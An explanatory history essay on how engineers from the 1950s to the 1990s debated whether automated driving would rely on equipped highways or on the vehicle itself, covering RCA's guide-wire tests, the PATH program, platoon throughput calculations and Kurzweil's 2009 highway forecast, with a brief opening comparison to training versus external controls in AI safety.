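# Road or vehicle: how 1990s forecasts misplaced the intelligence in automated driving, and what that says about AI safety controls

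## Automated highways before 1991, and the terms the subject needs

An automated highway system is a highway and a set of specially equipped vehicles, designed together so that the vehicles need no action from a driver. American engineers worked on such systems, on and off, from the 1950s to the 1990s, and many people came to assume that cars would drive themselves only on roads equipped to help them. *How My Predictions Are Faring*, published in 2010 by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, reviews a forecast of this kind from his 1999 book, that by 2009 cars on long trips would lock onto a highway's control sensors while their drivers relaxed. That did not happen. Automated driving instead came to ordinary roads, relying mainly on sensors and computers in the car, with some support from fleet operators and digital maps.

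Developers of advanced AI can try to train safe behavior into a model or put limits, checks and off-switches around it, and it is far from settled which will matter more for safety. Experts on automated highways faced a related question when they predicted which functions the road would perform and which the vehicle would, and the answer is now largely known. To judge their predictions fairly, readers need to know what those functions were and what engineers wanted the road to do.

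### The functions of driving

A driver, human or automated, has to find the lane and stay in it, keep a distance from the car ahead, notice obstacles, and coordinate with other cars when merging or changing lanes. Somebody also has to keep unexpected obstacles off the road, which drivers rarely think about because fences and highway crews do it. Engineers can handle these jobs with equipment in the vehicle, messages between vehicles, or equipment in the road.

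| Function | In the vehicle | Among vehicles | In the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the lane | A camera picks out painted lines and road edges | A car follows the reported path of the car ahead | A cable or a row of magnets marks the lane |
| Keeping distance | Radar measures the gap and a computer adjusts the speed | Each car transmits its speed and braking to the car behind | Buried loops register each passing car, and roadside circuits signal the next one |
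| Detecting obstacles | Radar or cameras scan the lane ahead | A car that meets an obstacle transmits a warning | Roadside monitors spot a stalled car and send a warning |
| Coordinating | A computer works out from its neighbors' movements when to merge | Cars settle by radio which one merges first | A control center assigns speeds and gaps |
| Keeping surprises off the road | No real equivalent: the car has to cope with whatever turns up | Cars announce their maneuvers, so at least they do not surprise one another | Fences, barriers and lanes closed to manual traffic |

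The columns overlap. Any method of automated steering needs something to detect and a sensor to detect it, and even the guided roads of the 1950s needed a sensor on the car. Cars with computer vision also depend on the road. Mechanix Illustrated's *Electronic Highway of the Future* (2017), an introduction to a reprinted article of 1958, calls the white lane marker the most important part of the highway for such cars. Unlike the equipment in guided roads, the paint is already there for human drivers. Vehicle-based automation needs no special equipment in the road, while infrastructure-based automation needs equipment in or beside the road, or lanes that a highway agency reserves and protects for automated cars.

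A car can't do the job in the bottom row of the table, such as keeping a deer off a highway. But the better the road does this job, the less the car has to do in the row for obstacles. In *The Dream of an Automated Highway*, an article for the Federal Highway Administration, Robert Ferlis (2007) explains that engineers in the 1990s simplified the environment because matching everything a human driver perceives looked too hard. They put cars behind physical barriers, away from people, animals and other traffic, so the control system had only known problems to solve: hold the lane, follow the car ahead, and return control to the driver at the exit. A dedicated lane is a lane of this kind, closed to manually driven traffic and usually walled off from it.

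### Three families of design

The Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), an expert committee's review of the federal research of the 1990s, describes three families of fully automated design that differ in how much of the work the road does. The consortium running that research had drawn them up.

Independent vehicles drive themselves using their own optical sensors, radar and computers. They travel among manually driven cars, often in the same lanes, without help from the road or messages from other cars. The committee thought this kind of automation might grow gradually out of products such as lane keeping and collision avoidance, without anyone having to build or convert a lane for it. But independent cars in mixed traffic probably could not drive close together or much faster than people do, so the highway would carry few extra cars.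 The committee also saw many open questions about how automated cars and human drivers would interact in the same lane.

In cooperative automation, vehicles carry similar equipment and also share information by radio. A car can signal to the cars behind it that it is about to brake, and several cars can coordinate a merge or a response to an obstacle. The road contributes little, perhaps some radio repeaters to boost the signals. Dedicated lanes were optional in principle, but the committee expected large gains in traffic only in lanes closed to manually driven cars.

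In the third family, infrastructure-supported driving, automated cars run on dedicated lanes behind fences, barriers or medians, and the roadway may help control them. Cars travel in platoons, groups that drive close together in one lane under coordinated control. Since one stretch of equipped road serves every car that uses it, each car could carry cheaper equipment. However, someone must build new lanes or take existing ones away from other drivers.

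Spacing mattered so much because, at a given speed, it largely determines a lane's throughput, the number of vehicles that pass a point in an hour. If cars of length L meters travel at v meters per second with gaps of g meters, throughput is 3,600 × v / (L + g). At 30 meters per second, about 67 miles per hour, a lane of 5-meter cars with two-second gaps, or 60 meters, carries about 1,660 cars an hour. With 15-meter gaps it carries 5,400, though real platoons would do somewhat worse because they need longer gaps between platoons. No driver can safely hold a 15-meter gap at that speed, and a car without radio contact has to leave room for whatever the car ahead might do. Anyone who wanted automation mainly to relieve congestion therefore had a reason to consider alternatives to the independent car.

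The three families also differ in who pays. The Transportation Research Board committee noted that independent cars might need very little public investment but would cost motorists more, while protected lanes might be financially and politically difficult for many local governments. The committee did not rank the three. It treated the choice as a matter for markets and politics as much as for engineering, which is one reason it doubted that a research program could settle it in a few years.

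### Location forecasts and timing forecasts

A timing forecast is a prediction of when machines will take over a function, and a location forecast is a prediction of which part of a system will perform it. Most predictions about automated highways contained both, and it is easy to check the timing and forget the location. When Kurzweil graded the 1999 sentence "Wrong (about ten years off)", the supporting evidence was robot-car races and Google's test cars. That evidence bears on the timing, but it counts against the location forecast because none of those cars steered by sensors in a highway.

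The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A forecast that gets the location right but the date ten years too early can be corrected by waiting. But if a highway department buries cable because a forecast got the location wrong, no car will ever use that cable. Because driving involves many functions, a location forecast can also be right about one and wrong about another. An expert might correctly expect good road paint to help cars find the lane, but be wrong about control towers.

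### The guided road, 1939 to 1960

The popular history of the automated highway begins with Futurama, a ride that the designer Norman Bel Geddes created for General Motors (GM) at the 1939 New York World's Fair. Visitors traveled in chairs a third of a mile over a scale model of the United States as it might look in 1960. According to the Computer History Museum's *Where to?*, the model covered more than 35,000 square feet. Ferlis recounts that its cars kept safe distances by what GM called "automatic radio control" while taking curves at up to 50 miles per hour. Bel Geddes relied largely on the shape of the road for steering, with trench-like lanes that would keep the cars apart, each in its own track. The museum traces the idea to the new German Autobahn and the railroads' electronic speed and collision controls.

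The exhibit was not based on any engineering work, so there was no project to abandon. *History of Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Auer, Feese and Lockwood, 2016) points out that in 1939 the United States did not have even ordinary interstate freeways, and many people owned no car. Congress created the Interstate network only in 1956, and engineers began to build working equipment for automated highways around then.

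Research engineers at General Motors (GM) ran early tests of cars in which radio and mechanical devices controlled steering and speed. The company promoted the idea as a way to make driving more comfortable. The Transportation Research Board committee notes that GM's pictures showed drivers reading the newspaper and drinking coffee, and that the company did not yet emphasize safety or highway capacity. GM's own history, *Automated Highway System Demo '97* (1997), lists a "highway of tomorrow" in 1956 and a demonstration of an electric guide-wire highway in 1958.

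The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) took up the problem for safety reasons. Its engineer Vladimir Zworykin, better known for his work on television, was troubled by the growing number of road deaths. Infostory's *Self-Driving Cars Just Around the Corner*, which reposts a history from the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, quotes his conclusion from a 1975 interview, a clear location forecast: "control of automobiles should be done by the road."

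RCA's scheme had three steps. The first was to locate every car. Engineers buried a series of wire loops in the lane, and an electronic circuit beside the road could detect the disturbance when a car passed over a loop. The second step was to signal that car's presence to the vehicle behind. The third was to add automatic controls that would brake or steer in response. RCA wanted to introduce the system gradually, and it had to work among ordinary cars at every stage.

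On October 10, 1957, RCA and the State of Nebraska tested part of the scheme on a 400-foot strip of public highway outside Lincoln. *Hands off the wheel*, an article from the optics society SPIE, reports that the driver still steered, watching the needle of a meter to hold his course, although later summaries often call the test driverless. Cars passing over the coils could also set off flashing roadside lights to warn other drivers in fog. The test showed that a road could detect cars and relay that information, but not yet that it could drive them.

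RCA got closer to that in 1960, on a test track in Princeton, New Jersey. Sensors on the front bumper picked up a cable in the road, and the car followed it. The cable also carried signals about obstructions ahead, such as road works or a stalled vehicle, and the car could respond by braking or changing lanes by itself. A reporter whose account Infostory reprints rode 80 to 100 feet behind another car and stopped smoothly 20 feet short of it. On the next run the system failed to register a stopped car. The demonstrator, who thought he had forgotten to flip a switch, had to use the brake pedal.

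RCA's engineers knew that keeping cars apart was harder than steering them. In a 1960 talk that appears in The Engineer's *July 1960 an automatically fast lane to the future*, an RCA engineer named Flory explained that steering took only a cable carrying alternating current down the middle of the lane and simple detectors on the car. Different lanes could use different frequencies, and a driver could choose a route by choosing a frequency. Preventing collisions involved two vehicles moving independently, and the designer could assume special equipment on only one of them. This was a good technical reason to put detection in the road, because a buried loop registers any car that drives over it, equipped or not, and engineers in 1960 had no comparable sensor they could mount on a car.

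The road, then, had to supply the cable, the loops, the roadside circuits and, in the fuller versions that GM and RCA imagined, control towers to manage traffic. Brown, a vice-president at RCA Laboratories, proposed a cooperative project on public roads to highway engineers. The promoters of the Nebraska test hoped other states would join, but SPIE reports that none did. The Henry Ford concludes in its museum catalogue entry, *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway*, that the system cost too much for practical use. According to Mechanix Illustrated, both companies moved on to more profitable things after more than a decade of trying.

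The cost explanation is probably right, though the estimates vary widely. Nebraska spent about $500 on the 1957 strip, mostly for wire and installation, or roughly $6,600 a mile. The history site Bunk uses a price of up to $200,000 per lane-mile and estimates that guided lanes might have added more than 40 percent to the cost of the Interstate system. But $200,000 is the top of a range published by two Ohio State engineers in 1969. The bottom was $20,000, and at that price the same calculation gives about 4 percent. Nobody knew which figure was more accurate. Demand was also weak, according to Bunk, and with few drivers asking for guided roads, even the lower figure may have been too much.

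### Ohio State, route guidance and the GM studies

The two engineers were Robert Fenton and Karl Olson. Researchers at Ohio State University began studying highway automation in the 1960s, when new freeways and cheap transistors made it look more practical. By then its main purpose had shifted from comfort to relieving congestion. In a 1969 article excerpted by Infostory, Fenton and Olson proposed a dual-mode system, in which a driver would steer by hand on ordinary roads and give up control on automated ones. They counted 1,296 ways to build such a system, presumably by multiplying the options for each function, and warned that choosing among them required great care.

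For steering, the Ohio State team built sensing coils for the car. To control the spacing between cars, the system needed communication links to a central station with complete information about the traffic, but Fenton and Olson left the best control strategy to further study. They were also wary of letting drivers override the system, since that would bring back the randomness that automation was meant to remove. They saw the potential for fewer accidents and a large increase in lane capacity, with estimates of up to 800 percent.

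Their cost figures show how much the design relied on the road. Equipment for one car would cost several hundred dollars. Computers and sensors for the highway would cost $20,000 to $200,000 per lane-mile, in 1969 money. A hundred miles of four-lane highway is 400 lane-miles, so a state would have to spend $8 million to $80 million before any driver had a reason to buy the car equipment. No state spent the money, and the dual-mode highway never opened to the public.

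Route guidance, which directs the driver rather than driving the car, ran into the same trouble in the same years. GM's Driver Aided Information and Routing system, from the mid-1960s, relied on magnets that GM engineers would bury every three to five miles to give the car its location in binary code. GM fitted the system to two cars and tested them on its own grounds, but lacked the resources to go further. The federal Bureau of Public Roads followed with a system in which cars exchanged radio messages with units at intersections, and built several prototypes, two of them in Washington. Auer and colleagues report that the project ended in the 1970s because the infrastructure was too expensive.

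Its replacement was map matching, which engineers developed in the 1970s. A computer on board the car estimates the car's movements and compares them with a stored digital map of the road network, so the car can work out its own position without a beacon in the road. Navigation had thus begun to move from the road to the vehicle some twenty years before Kurzweil's forecast. This was a precedent, but not one that engineers should necessarily have extrapolated from. Reading a stored map is far easier than seeing a stalled truck, and an error leads to a wrong turn instead of a crash.

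GM made one more attempt, this time with federal money. In the late 1970s the Department of Transportation paid the company to examine concepts for a fully automated highway and identify the best configuration, one that the country could develop and deploy before the end of the century. These were systems studies, so GM had to compare designs with different ways of steering and spacing vehicles and equipping the road, but did not have to build one. Federal funding stopped in 1980, and GM's reports came out that year and the next. The Transportation Research Board committee saw the studies' lasting influence in their method of specifying one complete system early and then deploying it, and that method came back in 1991.

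### PATH and the law of 1991

During the 1980s, interest in full automation survived mostly in research groups, while carmakers and government agencies grew more interested in partial aids such as collision warnings. The most important group was California's Program on Advanced Technology for the Highway (PATH), later renamed Partners for Advanced Transit and Highways. The state's transportation department, Caltrans, and the University of California, Berkeley, founded it in 1986. For the first time since RCA lost interest, automated highways had a staff with steady backing from an agency that owned roads.

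In the late 1980s the Interstate system was nearly complete, but traffic was still growing fast, and in many cities new lanes cost too much or met too much opposition. Advocates from industry, government and universities responded by forming a voluntary group called Mobility 2000 to promote electronics as a way to get more out of existing highways. The field became known as "intelligent vehicle-highway systems", and later "intelligent transportation systems". Most of its planners expected automation to come only in the distant future, after many smaller products had led to it.

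In the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991 (ISTEA), the U.S. Congress ordered the Secretary of Transportation to develop a prototype of an automated highway and vehicle. The goal was to open the "first fully automated roadway or an automated test track" by 1997. The system had to accommodate equipment installed in both new and existing cars, and the work had to include research on human factors, meaning how people would interact with the machines.

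In the four-sentence provision, Congress did not define a fully automated highway or specify how much of the intelligence should be in the road. The wording "or an automated test track" also let the department meet the deadline without automating any public road. The department responded with two parallel efforts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, its vehicle safety agency, studied in-car devices that could warn drivers or brake in an emergency. The Federal Highway Administration took on the automated highway, for which the department set up a national consortium in 1994.

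The law authorized roughly $650 million over six years for all intelligent transportation work. The department budgeted about 10 percent of its research and development funds in this field for the automated highway program, so the program's share was on the order of $65 million. Accounts of the law often get this wrong. Smithsonian Magazine's *The National Automated Highway System That Almost Was*, for example, assigns the full $650 million to technology for driverless cars on an automated highway.

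In the act, the U.S. Congress authorized $659 million for the field for fiscal years 1992 to 1997. Of this, $501 million was for a corridors program, which would put intelligent systems to use on busy routes, and $158 million was for everything else. At least half of the program's money had to go to between three and ten corridors with features such as traffic at least one and a half times as dense as the national average, serious ozone pollution and little room to add capacity.

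## What forecasters of the 1990s expected, and why they relied on the road

In the 1991 act, Congress set a date for an automated highway but left its design open, so planners, engineers and journalists made their own forecasts. Most expected the road to provide a substantial share of the automation. They agreed less about when this would happen, and some of the same organizations also expected cars to gain automatic functions one at a time. The engineers who believed automation needed the road had good reasons, most of which concerned what sensors could do in 1993 and what highway agencies wanted to buy.

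### Plans and surveys

The US Department of Transportation's *Report to Congress on Intelligent Vehicle-Highway Systems* (1990) listed automated vehicle control as one of four branches of the new field, along with traffic management, driver information and freight. In 1992, strategic plans from the department and from ITS America, a nonprofit association that advised the government, set a timetable for it. The Transportation Research Board committee found two routes to full automation in both plans.

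On the gradual route, carmakers would start with devices that warn drivers about a car in the blind spot or help them see at night. They would then add devices that brake in an emergency or adjust the car's speed to the car ahead. Over the long run, these devices would merge with traffic-control equipment into a system that could drive. On the accelerated route, the government and its partners would choose one design for a fully automated highway and encourage industry and the states to build it. ITS America called automatic control "long-term" and in the same plan repeated the act's goal for 1997. It also expected the new systems to double or triple a corridor's traffic capacity once they included automation.

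An engineer could expect automation to develop gradually and still expect it to end in specially equipped highways. In one description from 1990 that the committee cites, electronic transmitters in the pavement would detect each car's position in its lane, report traffic to a control center and help drivers stay in the lane.

The Federal Highway Administration's research plan for fiscal year 1993 was more definite. It describes "a system of instrumented vehicles and highways" for hands-off driving. Under the plan, the 1997 demonstration would show that the idea was feasible, and the program would then produce a performance specification. Carmakers and highway agencies would use the specification to put automated highways into service late in the next decade, so roughly 2007 to 2009. Owners could also drive these cars on ordinary roads, but the agency assumed that the cars would drive themselves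 only on the instrumented stretches.

*Delphi forecast and analysis of intelligent vehicle-highway systems IVHS through 1991* (Underwood, 1992) reports a survey of experts from North America, Europe and Japan. In a Delphi survey, panelists answer anonymously, see a statistical summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. The panel estimated what 30 systems would cost a vehicle's owner and what share of the market each would reach, with separate market figures for luxury sedans and sports coupes, commercial vehicles, public fleets and other groups of buyers. Underwood asked the panelists to answer only about systems they felt qualified to judge. That reduces guesswork, but it probably also gave people who worked on a technology a large say in its forecast.

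For early deployment, Underwood picked out radio-based information, emergency calling, two kinds of navigation, collision warnings, adaptive cruise control, automatic braking and automatic toll collection. Toll collection needs roadside equipment and radio information needs a transmitter, but the rest are mostly things a driver buys with the car, and none requires rebuilding a lane. The list shows that experts expected the first commercial products to be in the vehicle. This is compatible with the highway agency's plan, since a panelist could expect radar cruise control in the 1990s and automated highways some decades later.

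### The press and Kurzweil

In the autumn of 1996, a Time reporter rode around Chrysler's test track in Chelsea, Michigan, in a Jeep with a machine bolted to its pedals and steering wheel. A wire in the lane gave the Jeep its reference point. The article also described the "smartway" that futurists had in mind. A driver would steer by hand on local roads, then merge into an automated lane, where the car would run at up to 140 miles per hour a few feet from its neighbors. Even in this popular picture, the system relied on both the road and the car, with guidance coils on either side of the lane to steer the car, and radar and automatic brakes in the car to keep it from hitting anything.

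David Cole, who ran a car-industry research office at the University of Michigan, told Time that the engineering would probably take another 20 years, or until about 2016. Japan's master plan called for fully automated cars on its roads by 2010. The Time article also gives 2002 as the deadline for an American prototype, but that was the department's own target for a finished design, not the deadline in the act.

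Chrysler was skeptical. Its chairman, Robert Eaton, asked whether carmakers would spend the rest of their lives in court, and its head of engineering technologies said the technology was not ready for the public. The company used the track to wear out test cars faster, simulating 100,000 miles of hard use in two weeks instead of six. During the reporter's ride, the project manager accidentally bumped an override button in the back seat, and the Jeep stopped abruptly.

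Time also reported that American programs were investing in highways while Japanese carmakers were adding one on-board feature after another. Sales of Japanese cars with navigation systems were projected to rise from 306,000 in 1994 to 750,000 in 1996, and the article pointed out that this business would be profitable whether or not the smart highway was ever built. The contrast was not absolute, because five of those carmakers also belonged to a government-led consortium that had turned four miles of new expressway into a proving ground.

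Kurzweil, a forecaster of computing, described a computerized chauffeur in his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). It would exchange signals with other cars and with sensors in the road. His 1999 book forecast sensor-guided highways by 2009 but said local roads would still be mostly conventional. When Kurzweil scored his 147 predictions for 2009, he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong, including the intelligent highway.

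Outside reviewers were harsher overall. *Assessing Kurzweil*, an exercise on the discussion site LessWrong, broke the same forecasts into 172 statements. Of the eighteen people who volunteered to grade them, nine did, each using a five-point scale and a different random order. Armstrong later described the results, in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, as about evenly split between right and wrong, and thought this pretty good for forecasts ten years ahead.

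Both scoring methods measured how true a statement had turned out to be, but neither could record that a function had arrived, or was on its way, in a different part of the system than predicted. One of the nine volunteers marked the statement about intelligent highways false and the one about conventional local roads true. The two answers counted equally, although hardly anyone in 1999 would have predicted the opposite for local roads.

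| Forecast | Basis | Where the equipment would be | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITS America, 1992 | Strategic plan | First in cars, later in cars and traffic-control systems together | First automated road or test track by 1997, general use "long-term" |
| Federal Highway Administration, 1992 | Research plan | In vehicles and highways | Late 2000s |
| Underwood, 1992 | Delphi survey | Mostly in cars, for the earliest products | Early years of the field |
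| Japan's master plan, in Time, 1996 | Government target | Tests on an equipped expressway | 2010 |
| Cole, in Time, 1996 | One expert's judgment | Automated lanes | About 2016 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | An author's forecast | Control sensors in long-distance highways | 2009 |

In the forecasts of full automation, cars would drive themselves on highways and people would drive on local streets. The cars would need something from the highway, at least for steering. The forecast dates fall within about a decade of one another, perhaps partly because the forecasters imitated each other, since they read the same plans and visited the same test tracks.

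John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had made a very different proposal in *Computer Controlled Cars*, which he wrote in the late 1960s and later added comments to. His car would have "almost all of the capabilities of a chauffeur". It could drop off its owner, park somewhere else and come back when summoned. It would need no change to existing roads, and would be worth having even for the first person to buy one. The last steps in his proposal were ones that the planners of 1992 put close to the beginning: his cars would obey traffic-control computers once somebody installed them, and he expected that highway agencies could eventually set aside freeway lanes.

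### What a car could sense in 1993

McCarthy's chauffeur had to see, and in the early 1990s vision was the weakest part of the scheme. A camera with 512 by 480 pixels, taking 30 pictures a second, produces about 7.4 million pixel values per second. A new personal computer of 1993 carried out about 100 million instructions per second, which left about 14 instructions per pixel to find the lane, spot other cars and tell a shadow from a tire. Research groups in Germany and the United States had cars that followed roads by camera, but only by ignoring most of the picture. A commercial product would have to work for years, at night, in rain and with snow on the lane markings, even if its owners skipped maintenance.

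A magnet in the pavement makes steering much simpler. A sensor under the bumper measures the strength and direction of the magnetic field as the car passes over it, and a small computer can use these measurements to work out how far the car is from the center of the lane. Rain, darkness and snow make almost no difference. The magnets use no power and have no moving parts or software. Engineers can also turn some of them upside down so that the sequence of north and south poles encodes a binary message about the next curve.

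In 1993 and 1994 the department had teams from universities and from the aerospace, car and electronics industries spend a year looking for problems with automated highways. The Transportation Research Board committee lists the main findings of these "precursor" studies. The teams considered magnetic markers or overhead wires the most promising technologies for steering, and they thought infrastructure-based systems could be the most cost-effective. They insisted that sensors and controls work in bad weather, which favored magnets over cameras. They also warned that automation could make cars less reliable by adding parts that might fail.

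These findings were mostly informed judgment, drawn from workshops, computer simulations, literature reviews and brainstorming. The department had also settled some of the answers in advance by assuming that cars would drive themselves on instrumented stretches of freeway-type roads, and that only instrumented cars could use those stretches. The teams compared more than a dozen configurations, with varying amounts of equipment in the road, but McCarthy's car, which would share any road with everybody else, was outside the assignment. Some of the organizations on the teams later joined the consortium that received the next round of federal money, so they had little reason to conclude that the whole idea was premature.

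The claim about cost depends on many people buying equipped cars and driving mostly on equipped roads. Suppose that road equipment costs $200,000 per lane-mile and saves each car owner $500 on sensors. Equipping a 20-mile lane costs $4 million, which equals the savings of 8,000 owners. If 50,000 people use the lane, they save $25 million, but 2,000 users would save only $1 million. The claim also assumes that owners can leave the expensive sensors out. Owners whose cars carry radar and a camera anyway, for collision warnings on ordinary streets, save much less when the state buries magnets in the road.

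The precursor teams anticipated some of this. They thought full vehicle automation would probably evolve gradually from collision warnings and emergency controls. They also thought designers must not let drivers relax completely, because a system that could make up for a totally inattentive driver would be expensive. Kurzweil, by contrast, described a driver who sits back and relaxes, and the general manager of Buick told Time that people would watch movies and catch up on paperwork.

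### A lane without surprises

Finding the lane was easier than detecting obstacles, which magnets in the road can't mark. At 29 meters per second, or 65 miles per hour, a car that brakes hard at 8 meters per second squared needs 29² / (2 × 8), or about 53 meters, to stop. If the brakes take a quarter of a second to respond, it travels another 7 meters first. The sensor therefore has to detect a dangerous object at least 60 meters away, in any weather, and the system has to tell correctly whether it is a fallen ladder or a paper bag. Missing one ladder may kill somebody, but if the car brakes for every paper bag, it may be hit from behind, and the owner will switch the system off.

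Engineers could not build a sensor that good at a reasonable price, so they proposed reducing the number of obstacles, such as ladders, on the road. The protected lane that Ferlis described followed this logic. Behind barriers, the car's computer does not have to predict what strangers will do, and a simpler sensor can detect the remaining hazards.

A barrier can't keep all debris out of a lane, because cars lose mufflers and truck loads come loose inside the fence as well as outside it. When a car stops in a walled lane, nobody can steer around it, and the precursor teams expected such incidents to cause serious disruption unless operators detected and cleared them quickly. The teams said only that obstacles and stray manual cars "may require barriers". Their case for the protected lane applied to urban areas. They concluded that in rural areas the system would have to cope with mixed traffic,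 because a state could hardly justify a separate lane for a few automated cars.

### Why highway agencies wanted throughput

It was also urban because cities had the congestion. According to the Transportation Research Board committee, Americans drove nearly five times as many miles in the 1990s as in 1950. Traffic on urban Interstates had risen 15 percent since 1985 on almost the same lanes, and more than 45 percent of these roads carried traffic above their design capacity. A mile of new federal-aid highway cost $2.8 million on average, excluding land, and much more in a large city. Equipment that doubled a lane's traffic could look cheap by comparison, even at the top of Fenton and Olson's 1969 range of cost estimates, which inflation had roughly quadrupled to $800,000 per lane-mile.

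Safety would not have justified the same plan. Urban Interstates carried nearly 15 percent of the country's traffic but had only 5 percent of its fatal crashes. The precursor teams estimated that automation could prevent 26 to 85 percent of crashes on those roads. If the top figure also held for fatal crashes, automating every urban Interstate would have prevented about 4 percent of the country's fatal crashes. This is roughly why the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration took little interest in automated highways and kept to its in-car devices. The two agencies were solving different problems, so they preferred to put the equipment in different places.

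Throughput depends mainly on spacing, and platoons have gaps of two sizes. Consider platoons of n cars, each car L meters long, with d meters between cars in a platoon and D meters between one platoon and the next. One platoon and the gap behind it take up nL + (n − 1)d + D meters of lane. At a speed of v meters per second, this gives

throughput = 3,600 × v × n / (nL + (n − 1)d + D)

This example uses v = 29, L = 5, d = 6.5 and D = 60. The long gap, D, matches the stopping distance worked out above, so a platoon could stop in time even if the platoon ahead hit a wall.

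| Cars per platoon | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,610 |
| 2 | 2,730 |
| 4 | 4,200 |
| 8 | 5,740 |
| 15 | 6,930 |

Human drivers who leave a gap of 1.5 seconds, or 43.5 meters, achieve a flow of about 2,150 cars per lane per hour. A lane of automated cars driving singly at the long gap would carry less traffic than that, while platoons of eight would carry more than two and a half times as much. Lengthening the platoons further adds less and less capacity, because the long gap is already spread over many cars, and the limit for an endless platoon is about 9,080. A longer platoon also exposes more people to the same crash, and the Transportation Research Board committee thought the danger of catastrophic pileups might call for safety methods like those of air travel.

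The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single car, because its spacing allows for the car ahead stopping dead, while the spacing inside a platoon assumes that won't happen. With a one-second gap instead, a lane of single automated cars would carry about 3,070 an hour, over 40 percent more than a lane of human drivers. But to match platoons of eight, the cars would have to follow at 13 meters, less than half a second behind. The formula also applies only to a lane in steady flow. Cars that enter, leave and change lanes need extra room, and the precursor teams expected the design of entrances and exits to have an important effect on throughput.

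### From short gaps to radio and separate lanes

Platoons need radio to shorten the delay before each car brakes. Suppose two cars are traveling at 29 meters per second and have identical brakes. If the second starts braking t seconds after the first, it travels 29 × t meters farther before it stops. For a person who takes one second to react, that is 29 meters. A car that has to detect the shrinking gap by radar might take 0.3 seconds and travel 8.7 meters farther, which is more than the 6.5 meters available. If the first car announces by radio that it is braking, the delay might fall to 0.1 seconds and the extra distance to 2.9 meters. Honda told Time that its system could safely follow 6 feet behind another car at 35 miles per hour, a gap of about 0.12 seconds.

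Delay also builds up along the line. If each car responds only to the car in front and takes 0.3 seconds to do so, the eighth car begins braking 2.1 seconds after the first. Each driver or computer tends to brake a little harder than the one ahead, so a slight slowdown at the front can become a violent one at the back. A radio message from the lead car reaches the other seven at nearly the same moment.

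But brakes differ from car to car. If the car in front can slow at 8 meters per second squared and the car behind at only 7, the second needs an extra 7.5 meters to stop from this speed, and no message between them can make up for that. Somebody has to know the condition of every car before it joins, so the precursor teams wanted cars to pass a check on entry, possibly while moving, and further checks during the trip.

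Short gaps also make it hard to share a lane with ordinary traffic. Equipped cars can form a platoon only if there are no unequipped cars between them. Suppose half the cars on a road have the equipment, which would take many years of sales, and they are scattered at random. The chance that a given equipped car has seven more directly behind it is one half to the seventh power, or less than 1 percent. Equipped cars could change lanes to find each other, but this would be slow and somewhat risky among manually driven cars. In a lane closed to manual traffic, every car could join a platoon from the first day.

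Closing a lane to ordinary cars reduces the road's capacity for them, though, and an engineer of the time could easily have calculated the effect. Four ordinary lanes at 2,150 cars an hour carry 8,600. If the state converts one of them, the other three carry 6,450. Unless at least 2,150 automated cars an hour, a quarter of the original traffic, use the converted lane, congestion gets worse for everybody. Building an extra lane avoids the problem, but the precursor teams thought that new roads and rights-of-way would be problematic in cities and that automated cars might have to use existing lanes. They also expected complaints about fairness if the lanes were reserved and the cars expensive.

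The case for relying on the road depended heavily on throughput. The teams also found that cars might not need to communicate with one another at all if they kept far enough apart. An agency willing to accept ordinary gaps would not have needed platoons or most of the radio messages, and would have lost the strongest argument for separate lanes. It would still have wanted help with steering and obstacles until on-board sensors improved. But it would have given up most of the extra capacity, and highway agencies had little reason to pay for automation that left the road as crowded as before.

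### What the road would decide

Someone or something has to control a platoon. Earlier designs had relied on control towers or a central station. In *Smart Cars on Smart Roads* (1993), Pravin Varaiya, an electrical engineer at Berkeley who worked with the PATH program, instead divided control into layers. Each layer handles one kind of decision and passes only a short instruction to the layer below.

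| Layer | What it decides | Where the computer is |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Which route each car takes through the highway network | Outside the car |
| Link | Lanes, target speed and platoon size for one stretch of highway | Beside the road |
| Planning | When to join a platoon, leave it or change lanes, by agreement with nearby cars | In the car |
| Regulation | How much to steer, accelerate and brake at each moment | In the car |

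When a car enters at a ramp, the network layer gives it a route. On the first stretch of highway, the link layer sends it a target lane, a speed of 29 meters per second, and a maximum platoon size of eight. The car's planning layer then sends a request to the leader of the platoon ahead. If that platoon has room and isn't already carrying out another maneuver, the leader accepts, and the car speeds up and closes the gap. To leave, the car requests a split, drops back until it is driving alone, and only then changes lanes toward the exit.

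Varaiya built every trip out of three maneuvers: merging two platoons, splitting one, and changing lanes. This made the problem small enough to analyze, because engineers could write each maneuver as a fixed exchange of messages and check that it never left two cars waiting for each other or heading for the same space. The regulation layer carried out the plan, using the lane markers, the car's own distance sensor and radio reports from the cars ahead to adjust the throttle, brakes and steering many times a second.

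The division of work between road and car depends on how quickly each decision must be made. A distant computer can set routes and target speeds, because a route decision can wait for seconds and a target speed can stay the same for minutes. But cars 6.5 meters apart can't delay braking while a message travels to the roadside and back. If the roadside computer failed, cars could still stay in their lanes and keep their distance, though traffic would flow less smoothly.

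On this smart road, the cars did most of the driving. Each car carried its own sensors, radio, control computer and powered steering and brakes, and negotiated its own maneuvers. Unlike the guided roads of the 1960s, the highway no longer kept cars apart. It still had to provide a reference for finding the lane, some coordination of the traffic as a whole, and freedom from surprises. Only the coordination needed a computer. A row of magnets marked the lane, and surprises were mostly prevented by concrete barriers and a rule about who could use it.

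## Cars that drove by their own cameras, 1985 to 1996

While highway agencies planned for magnets and barriers, research groups in Munich and Pittsburgh built cars that steered by camera on ordinary roads. Both groups made long trips on public highways in 1995, so anyone forecasting automated driving that winter could have known about them. The trips were good evidence that a car could find its lane, but much weaker evidence that it could cope with whatever was in it.

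### Predicting the next picture

In 1985, Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, chose freeway driving as his group's first task. His 1997 survey, *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision*, calls freeways the best-structured environment for an autonomous vehicle. Builders follow strict rules for lane widths, curves and slopes, no roads cross at the same level, and drivers usually don't have to watch for people or animals coming from the side. His cars needed no special equipment in the road, but they benefited from a road that already prevented most surprises.

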